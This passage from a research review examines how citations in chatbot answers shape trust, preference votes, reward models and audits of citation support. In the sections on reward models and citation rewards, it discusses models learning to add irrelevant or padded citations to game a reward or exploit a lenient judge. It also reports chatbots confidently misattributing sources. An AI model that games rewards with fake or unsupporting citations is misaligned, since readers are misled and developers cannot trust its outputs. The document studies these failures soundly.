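Citations can also help people judge claims about data. The chatbots in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cited the analytic steps and results behind each claim about a dataset. Compared with no explanation, these citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. Showing the underlying code worked less well on incorrect claims than the citations did. Like the trials of trust, this study used ratings, but it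 reported those for correct and incorrect claims separately.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured, as the Theta experiment shows. When Theta gave a wrong one-sentence answer, adding links raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 but made them less likely to accept the answer. If Kim and colleagues had collected only the ratings, they might have concluded that links make false answers more persuasive.

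Stated trust is still somewhat related to behaviour. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Li and Aral found that people spent slightly less time on answers they trusted more. But we can't identify overtrust from trust scores without knowing which answers were right.

How easily a reader can use the source also matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, takes the Theta experiment as evidence that features that make an answer easier to verify work differently from features that make it look more authoritative. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people opened one in only a quarter of cases. Those cases account for more than half of the improvement in accuracy, assuming the people who clicked would otherwise have done no better than average. Numerals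 that few people hover over, or icons in a screenshot, mostly just make an answer look authoritative. They raised trust modestly in one trial and hardly at all in the other.

The trials also differ in whether the sources were relevant and in what they said. Ding and colleagues tested poor citations, as did Li and Aral, but both teams mostly didn't know whether the answers were accurate. Kim and colleagues and Si and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, but gave readers generally sound sources, so a careful reader could often find the correction there. None of these trials deliberately paired wrong answers with real, relevant sources that seemed to back them, as a cherry-picked quotation does. The best evidence on that case still comes from the experiments with advisers who chose their own quotations.

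## What preference votes reveal about citations

On two public websites, Search Arena and SciArena, people ask their own questions, read answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the answer they prefer. These votes come from a more natural setting than the randomised trials, and developers can train models on them. On Search Arena, which is open to anyone, people favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones. On SciArena, where the voters were researchers, citations that failed to support the text counted against an answer.

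### Estimating what voters like

A vote records which answer won but not why. To estimate how much citations matter, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. It gives each language model a strength score. If *d* is the first model's score minus the second's, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%, as in WebGPT's reward model.

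Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how to add features of the answers themselves:

*d* = (strength of model A − strength of model B) + *c* × *z*

Here *z* is how much more of a feature, such as length, answer A has than the other answer, and *c* is the feature's coefficient. A regression finds the strengths and coefficients that best fit all the votes. Li and colleagues normalise *z* by dividing the difference between the two answers by their total, because a gap of 20 words matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between 500 and 520.

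Search Arena's coefficient for the number of citations is 0.209. It applies to the normalised difference in citation counts between two answers, so one unit is not the same as one extra citation. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that leads by one unit would win about 55% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.209)) = 0.552.

Including each model's strength in the analysis helps separate the appeal of citations from the general quality of models that cite a lot. But a model may also write a better answer when it finds more sources, and voters who reward the content will then seem to be rewarding the citations. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in their analysis and hoped to follow it with randomised trials.

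### Votes from the general public

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from a site whose users came from 136 countries. The answers had citations that users could click. Only 19% of the questions asked for a specific fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or practical guidance, which often have no single right answer. Three experts reviewed 100 of the conversations and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, so people were not voting at random. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a sign of what the user liked, not of which answer was correct.

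The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for citations. A longer answer has more room for citations, but length doesn't seem to explain their whole effect. In an early analysis of 7,000 votes, Arena, which runs the site, found that length and citations both stayed significant when it included them together. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) reports the same result for the full data.

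Citations mattered most for questions that called for analysis. They had no significant effect for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because a user can try the advice and see if it works.

To find out whether users cared what the sources said, Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of the pages cited in about 780 conversations. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and labelled each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The coefficient was about 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

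On a conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users are "not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources". In their paper, they more cautiously suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users, and they describe their analysis as purely correlational.

The cautious version is easier to defend. The researchers inspected irrelevant citations and found some invented connections, but also loosely related pages and claims that departed only subtly from the source. A user might find a loosely related page useful. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect how much an answer covers. And contradictions may have been too rare in this small sample for a penalty to show up. Still, if most users had opened the citations and cared whether they supported the text, the two coefficients, 0.29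 and 0.27, would probably be clearly further apart.

Users' votes varied slightly with the type of website cited. Answers that linked to technology sites, blogs or social media were more likely to win, while those that linked to Wikipedia were less likely to (a coefficient of −0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or not current enough, for the question.

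Yang looked more closely at news sources, using 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news outlet. Neither the outlets' quality ratings nor their political leaning had a significant effect on votes. But around nine in ten of the rated news citations were to high-quality outlets, so users saw few low-quality ones.

Miroyan and colleagues also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Text Arena, a sister site for general chat, and hid the search version's citations. Users preferred the search version 143 times and the version without search 156 times, with 245 ties. On factual questions they preferred the search version, so searching evidently improved those answers in ways that didn't depend on visible citations.

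On Search Arena, where citations were visible, search models beat the version without search by 126 votes to 90. The citations may not explain the change, because people ask different questions on the two sites and the version without search faced a range of search models on Search Arena instead of the same model with search.

### Votes from researchers

For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training. For each question, the site finds 30 relevant extracts from papers and gives them to both models. It then converts the answers to plain text with citations in a standard format, so that appearance has less influence on the votes. When a second expert in a similar field judged the same pair of answers, they agreed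 with the first 82% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues report 20,832 votes. For a random sample of 3,000, they had OpenAI's o4-mini label whether each citation supported the text. The table compares their coefficients with Search Arena's. The percentages show how often an answer would win if it led by one unit in an otherwise even contest.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
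| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The researchers barely responded to the number of citations but favoured answers whose citations were correct. Because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, the negative coefficient could come mostly from contradictions. In that case, the two groups of voters would be less different than they appear in the table.

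Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes in which both answers had citations and one won. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that effects could vary with the subject, question type and pair of models. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.

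Suppose one answer cites four papers once each, and another cites one of those papers five times and the other three once each. The second answer has twice as many citations, but its citation diversity, measured as Shannon entropy, is about 1.5, compared with 2 for the first. The results suggest that researchers would tend to prefer the first answer. With the answer's length and how much it says that the other answer doesn't held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The diversity effect was barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

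Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset with 169 usable votes from PhD-level annotators. Greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5, though both figures are imprecise with so few votes. Some answers had a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited, which readers can spot without opening a source. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

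### Why the two groups of voters differ

The obvious explanation is expertise, since researchers who ask about their own field may know the cited papers and can recognise a wrong citation without looking it up. Similarly, outside specialists mentioned factual accuracy more often than WebGPT's raters did. But SciArena's researchers also had training, which Search Arena's users did not, so the votes can't show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

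Access to the cited sources is a weaker explanation, because voters on both sites could open them. The researchers may have done so more often, but the votes don't show whether they did.

How the sites work probably matters too. On SciArena, both models choose from the same 30 extracts, so an answer with more citations doesn't come from a wider search. On Search Arena, each system runs its own search. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more web content cited more sources and won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the standard version. A user there could reasonably take extra citations as a sign of a better-researched answer.

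Some of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive effect of citation count on SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one in votes from the same site, so voter expertise can't explain the difference. An answer with more citations usually draws on more sources, so a simple count mixes the effects of both. Once source diversity is held constant, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again. Search Arena's figure of 0.209 doesn't separate citation count from source diversity either, and may reflect a preference for more sources rather than more citations.

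Hou and colleagues also left out answers with no citations. In the trial by Ding and colleagues, trust rose when an answer had one citation instead of none, but hardly rose further with five. If votes follow the same pattern, much of the Search Arena effect could come from comparisons in which one answer had few citations or none. Yang's news comparisons fit this idea, since both answers always had at least one citation and the number of citations no longer had a significant effect. With only 1,534 comparisons, though, Yang could easily have missed a modest effect.

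### What reward models and model judges learn

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula too, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, but they score each answer instead of each language model. Any feature that predicts votes can raise an answer's score, even if it doesn't make the answer better. Length is a well-known example, and some reward models also give higher scores to answers with bold text and exclamation marks.

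A reward model trained on votes like Search Arena's could learn to score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones, and irrelevant citations are much easier to produce. This would be a cruder failure than the one Nakano and colleagues predicted for WebGPT, because the model writing the answers would only need to add links, not find convincing evidence. With votes like SciArena's, adding irrelevant citations should lower the score. In their poster, Miroyan and colleagues give Olmo 3, a family of open models, as an example of training with Search Arena data, but they don't say whether the developers used the votes or only the conversations.

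*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that training can reward the number of citations. Its researchers built a stand-in for a reward model from 14,400 texts, half of them by models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The stand-in's preferences were sensitive to citation count. Base models averaged 0.09 citations per text and fully trained ones 1.31, and some of the increase came during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This doesn't show that a preference for citations caused the increase, since post-training changes a model's writing in many other ways.

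Developers often use language models instead of people to choose between answers. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena answers to four open models and asked which was better. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork was trained specifically to judge. None could open the cited papers. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

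| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, although the judges could not check whether the sources supported the answers. Their preferences differed on the number of citations. Training a model on Skywork's choices might teach it to cite sparingly, while training on Gemma's would not clearly push it towards more or fewer citations.

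On ResearchQA, none of the four judges significantly penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, which had lost answers 10 points with human voters. Hou and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the reference lists. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. However, the judges reacted more to a wrong year in the past than to one in the future, even though a future year is obviously impossible. When the researchers swapped the web addresses so that links no longer matched their titles, preferences fell by only 2 to 4 points. The judges noticed when a reference looked odd, but they did not appear to check it.

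These differences limit how well model judges can replace researchers. When Zhao and colleagues tested model judges on SciArena votes, the best one, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Hou and colleagues recommend clearer instructions on judging citations, tools that show human voters the key passages, and access to the cited documents for model judges. Access matters for reward models as well. Even if every vote came from a researcher who had read the sources, a reward model that sees only the answer could learn only the outward signs of good citation, such as a varied reference list, and not how to check the sources. A model in training can imitate those signs.

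Developers can also reward a model directly for citations that support its claims. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a system for writing research reports that is trained with a two-part citation reward. The first part is the share of citations that point to passages the system retrieved. For the second, a model splits the report into claims, and a judge compares each cited claim with the cited passages. The claim gets 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 1 point if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. The reward combines these points with a precision score for the citations, so padding a report with irrelevant links should no longer raise the reward.

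This approach depends on the judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models' judgments with reference labels and found that the models wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. Three of the eight accepted more citations overall than were labeled as supporting their claims. A model trained with a lenient judge can learn to exploit whatever the judge lets through, and one trained with a strict judge can learn to hedge or cite less. Even an error-free judge would give full marks to a cherry-picked quotation, because the passage does support the claim.

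## Audits of whether citations support the claims

Votes show which citations people like, but not whether the sources support the claims. In an audit, people or a language model check this by opening each source cited in a system's answers and judging whether it supports the statement. Audits since 2023 have repeatedly found citations that don't support their statements. The failure rates vary greatly, partly because the auditors counted different things.

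### Citation recall and precision

Many audits use some version of two scores, which Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, set out in 2023:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Under this definition, nearly every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic". Exceptions include a chatbot's remarks about itself. When a statement cites several pages, it counts as supported if the pages together back all of it. A page that backs only part of the statement counts towards precision if the cited pages together back it fully and no single page does so alone.

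Take a made-up answer about a bridge, with four statements and five citations, to pages A to E.

| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | The year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 500 metres long and has eight lanes. | B, C | B gives the length, C the number of lanes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It cost more than any earlier bridge in the country. | D, E | D gives the cost but no comparison, E describes another bridge | No | 0 of 2 |
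| It will last another century. | None | – | No | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. A system could improve either score without becoming more useful. For example, deleting citations D and E would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%.

The third and fourth statements count equally against recall, but they would probably affect a reader differently. A reader can see that nothing backs the fourth, because it has no citation. The third has two citations, but they don't support it. Precision is therefore closer to the worry about persuasion, because it measures how often a citation fails to support its statement.

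Neither score can show whether anyone was misled. No reader takes part in an audit, so there is no false acceptance rate. The bridge may have been the most expensive, and then someone who believes the third statement has a true belief and a bad reference. Someone else might open page D and notice that it doesn't back the statement. An audit measures how often a reader would be wrong to assume that the cited page backs the statement. Measuring how often readers make that assumption requires experiments with people.

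### Four search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the first large audit of this kind. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included past Google searches, debate topics, how-to searches and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They took others from the ELI5 forum within five minutes of posting, so that the engines couldn't find the forum's answers.

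Thirty-four people who had passed a qualification test judged the answers, spending about four minutes on each. They first saw an answer without its citations and rated its fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5. Then they saw the citations and judged how well they supported each statement. Three people judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Usefulness |
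| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

Going by average recall, only about half of the statements had full support, but YouChat accounts for much of the shortfall. Without it, the average would be 65%. Average precision is less affected by any single system, and by that measure about a quarter of the citations did not support their statements.

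Support was worst on open-ended questions. Average recall was 44% and precision 68% on the All Souls essay questions, compared with 66% and 82% on Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines wrote statements without evidence when they found no page that answered a question directly.

Engines with better citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness and fluency. Citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with usefulness and −0.84 with fluency. For citation recall, the correlations were −0.53 and −0.76, respectively.

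Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but it didn't answer the question. YouChat wrote a relevant paragraph about society without citations.

This pattern would matter for persuasion if it were general. People are probably more suspicious of clumsy answers than polished ones, so if polished answers had the worst citations, people would check the wrong answers. Developers who trained a model on ratings of usefulness could also select for poor citations without anyone noticing.

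But the correlations are calculated from only four points, the averages for the four engines. With four points and no real relationship, every correlation from −1 to 1 is about equally likely (assuming normally distributed data). A correlation as strong as 0.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one as strong as 0.53 nearly half the time. The result for recall and usefulness also depends entirely on YouChat, since the correlation for the other three engines is +0.96.

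The four engines differed in many other ways, and their usefulness ratings all fell between 4.34 and 4.62. Comparing better-cited and worse-cited answers from the same engine would be far more informative. Liu and colleagues don't think the trade-off is inevitable. Regardless of the correlation, their ratings show that people can find answers fluent and useful even when many of the citations are bad.

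### Five later audits

Journalists and media researchers ran two of the later audits. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how assistants answer questions about the news.

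Stanford researchers audited medical answers with SourceCheckup, a system described by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The other two audits include deep research tools. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public products, while *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in its own research agent.

| Audit | Date | Systems | Sample | Judge |
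| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tow Center | Tests in February 2025 | 8 chatbots with search | 1,600 queries | Researchers, by hand |
| EBU | Published October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Over 3,000 answers in 14 languages | Journalists |
| Stanford HAI on SourceCheckup | Journal article 2025 | 5 language models | 1,200 questions, over 40,000 pairs of statement and source | A language model |
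| Venkit and colleagues | Results as of August 2025 | 9 search and deep research tools | 303 questions per tool | GPT-5 |
| Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | 14 models in one agent | 130 queries | A language model |

### Dead links and wrong sources

The Tow Center's audit found the most broken links. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had citations that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited an invented or broken address. The other six chatbots cited such addresses far less often. Onweller and colleagues found that at least 94% of links worked for each of the 11 proprietary models they tested, compared with 81% and 84% for two of the three open models.

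These results don't show that links became more reliable between 2025 and 2026, because the studies set different tasks. The Tow Center asked chatbots for the address of a particular article, sometimes from a publisher that had blocked the chatbot, while Onweller and colleagues let their agent cite whatever it found. Onweller and colleagues also counted a link as broken if a paywall or a block on automated visitors kept them out, so some broken links may have been real. Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of their web addresses for similar reasons and left those sources out.

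A working link may still lead to the wrong page. The chatbots in the Tow Center's tests answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The researchers had chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

The chatbots rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers when they could have declined.

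The Tow Center ran each query only once and acknowledges that few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so its error rates are weak evidence about ordinary answers. Some of the citations also led to copies of the right article on Yahoo News or AOL, which is bad for the publisher but still lets a reader check the text.

In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged assistants' answers to ordinary news questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. According to the press release, which Library Learning Space reposted, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

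The 31% covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it isn't the share of answers with a false citation. An answer that names no source may be unhelpful, but it contains no citation that could persuade a reader. EBU guidance published alongside the study lists invented links, inaccurate claims about sources and misattributed copies as separate errors. The judges worked for news organisations with a stake in the outcome, and the broadcasters have since been pressing regulators to act. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, but a replication by people outside the industry would be valuable.

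The study followed a round the BBC published in February 2025, and results had improved somewhat since then. EBU members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still used the October 2025 figures.

Onweller and colleagues measured relevance separately from support. For the proprietary models, between 81% and 96% of citations led to a page on the same topic as the claim. This standard is easy to meet, since a page about Berlin's nightlife might well count as relevant to a claim about Berlin.

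### Claims that the source does not support

The SourceCheckup audit used a program to split medical answers into single statements and a language model to compare each statement with the sources provided. Most of the five models struggled to produce relevant sources, and four often made sources up. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, notes that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents before answering.

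Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages were relevant to the claim far more often than they supported it. Their strictest test, Fact Check, checks whether the cited page backs the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 77% of the time. GPT-5 Mini passed 39% of the time, although about nine in ten of its citations were relevant. A reader who checks only that the linked page is about the right subject would miss most of these failures.

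Some of the failures may come from the scoring. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues don't mention this limit for Fact Check, but if it applied, Fact Check would have missed support further down a long page. The sample also seems to be about 30 queries per model instead of 130, because the rates at which models produced a usable report are all multiples of one-thirtieth.

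In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other actions the agent could take. GPT-5.4 passed Fact Check 79% of the time with a limit of 2 actions and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant throughout, so the longer reports would have looked just as well sourced.

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. This is plausible, but they give no margins of error, and the scoring may exaggerate the decline. They checked each claim against one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from three pages could fail three times. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences like that.

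The DeepTRACE audit used 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The table shows three of its measures for the deep research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. An unsupported statement is a relevant statement that none of the answer's listed sources supports. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

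| Tool | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |

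Some of these numbers are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and roughly six citations (0.2 per statement), of which three or four were accurate. Only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and almost none of those had support from any listed source. For both results to hold, most of the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in its table. The large gap between GPT-5 deep research and the other tools may well be real, but a figure like 97.5% needs confirmation.

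A more recent result looks much better. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. The cited sources did not support one in nine claims.

These numbers can't be lined up by date to show a trend, because the audits judge answers by different rules. In the bridge example, citation precision is 60% under the rules of Liu and colleagues, because pages B and C jointly support the second statement. Venkit and colleagues judge each source alone, so only page A would count and citation accuracy would be 20%. The share of unsupported statements in the same answer would be 50% under the first set of rules and 75% under the second. To find a trend, researchers would have to ask newer systems the same questions and judge the answers by the same rules. The BBC and EBU rounds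 come closest to this, but they cover only news.

### One-sided answers

A cherry-picked answer can score 100% on both recall and precision. To detect the problem, an auditor needs to know what evidence the answer left out.

Venkit and colleagues asked debate questions worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the position in the question and one against it. More than half of the answers from each deep research tool were one-sided. For the ordinary search tools, the rate ranged from about 50% to over 80%.

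GPT-5 deep research had the best-supported statements of any tool in the table, but 54.7% of its debate answers were still one-sided. Venkit and colleagues also show an example in which the tool sided with the questioner on two opposite versions of the same question. Nakano and colleagues worried about this behaviour when they varied the wording of WebGPT's questions.

Somebody who asks why renewables can't replace fossil fuels has asked for reasons on one side, so an answer that this measure counts as one-sided may be a fair reply. The measure also counts an answer as balanced if it contains a single sentence of dissent. Because Venkit and colleagues classified the statements in an answer, not its sources, they can't tell whether a tool found opposing evidence and left it out or never found any.

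The wording of the questions may explain part of the high rate. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used neutral debate questions, such as whether private companies should manage public utilities. They noticed that the engines could give balanced answers by copying lists of pros and cons from web pages, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

Confidence also matters, because a one-sided answer that expresses doubt gives the reader some warning. Among the deep research tools, at most about 20% of debate answers were both one-sided and strongly confident. More than 90% of the debate answers from Perplexity's ordinary search were very confident, and over 83% were one-sided.

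A direct audit of cherry-picking would start from a known body of evidence, such as all the trials in a systematic review, and compare what the answer cites with what it omits. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, describes ReportBench, a test that derives its reference standard from published literature surveys. A similar method could show whether omitted studies tend to contradict the answer. But the survey found that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

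*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week. A support check would pass those citations because the pages do describe the concept. The researchers mostly failed with other topics, perhaps because those topics already had genuine pages that competed with the posts.

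### Citations that played no part in the answer

Support checks also don't show whether the cited page influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in documents that Command R+ had already cited for something else. The model then cited those documents for the planted phrases in 55% of cases, almost as often as when the phrases were planted in relevant documents it had not cited before. The researchers report in their abstract that "up to 57%" of citations were unfaithful, but this is the highest of their three results and comes from altered documents.

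They also describe a more direct test, which they did not run. If a model cites a page for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a researcher could change the page to name another city. A model that had relied on the page should now give a different answer or rely on something else. If it still answers "Berlin" and cites the altered page, it did not base its answer on that page.

Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't reflect where the answer came from. Command R+ receives the documents before it writes, and Wallat and colleagues chose it because such models have a better chance of citing faithfully.

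In deep research tools, several agents may handle a source's content before one writes the final sentence. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a writing agent that draws on a plan, one-page notes from other agents and a numbered list of verified web addresses. The plan usually has no citations, and some sentences in the report may be based only on the titles in the list. A citation may therefore point to a page that the writing agent never read.

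If a system answers from memory and then looks for a supporting page, its support score measures how well it finds agreement. Many false claims have a page that supports them, as GopherCite's Red Bull answer showed, so such a system could score very well even though its citations provided almost no independent check on its answers.

Matching is an even weaker test for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, whose sources are thousands of entries in experiment logs. Many entries contain the same value for different quantities, so a number in a paper can match an unrelated entry.

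An outside auditor usually can't alter the pages that a commercial search engine retrieves, which may be why audits of these products measure support rather than faithfulness. The rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use is therefore unknown.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Large audits depend on language models as judges because people are too slow. Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgements of support. To test GPT-5 as the judge, they had two people do 100 of the same checks and found a correlation of 0.62 between the model and the people. If the model and the people each found support about half the time, they would have agreed in roughly 81% of cases. That is close to the agreement between people in the audit by Liu and colleagues, although the tasks differed and 100 checks is a small sample.

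Stanford HAI reports that the SourceCheckup model agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than doctors agreed with each other. A model can do this without being better than any one doctor, because a consensus is easier to match than an individual's judgment. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them will agree 82% of the time, while the majority verdict will be right about 97% of the time. A model that is also right 90% of the time will then agree with the majority in about 88% of cases.

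Onweller and colleagues adjusted their Fact Check judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often the judge and the reviewers agreed.

A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out when systems are compared, but a judge that is too strict lowers every score. With judges as strict as the models tested in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a system with perfect citations would score between 53% and 82%. Most of the proprietary models in the audit by Onweller and colleagues scored between 45% and 77%, so a strict judge could account for a good part of the apparent failures. A lenient judge would hide real failures.

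A model used as a judge may also favour answers from related models. GPT-5 judged the DeepTRACE answers, and GPT-5 deep research did best. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain this, though, because GPT-5 with web search had the lowest citation accuracy in the table.

Mistakes by model judges could also affect the Search Arena result that irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones. If Gemini often mislabelled one kind of citation as the other, the two associations would look more alike than they were.

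## Whether readers check sources, and what helps them

A citation that doesn't support its claim does little harm to a reader who opens the source and notices. Most readers don't open it, though some may have good reasons not to. Researchers have tried several ways to make checking easier or readers warier. Some helped people catch more wrong answers, while others only lowered their reported trust.

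### How often people open a source

The main evidence on Google's AI Overviews comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew obtained the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025 and re-ran their Google searches to see which ones produced an AI summary. About 18% did. The address after each search in the records showed where the person went next.

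Wikipedia provides a baseline from before AI search, because its articles also back their statements with numbered references. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded how readers, excluding editors, used references in the English edition over four weeks in 2019.

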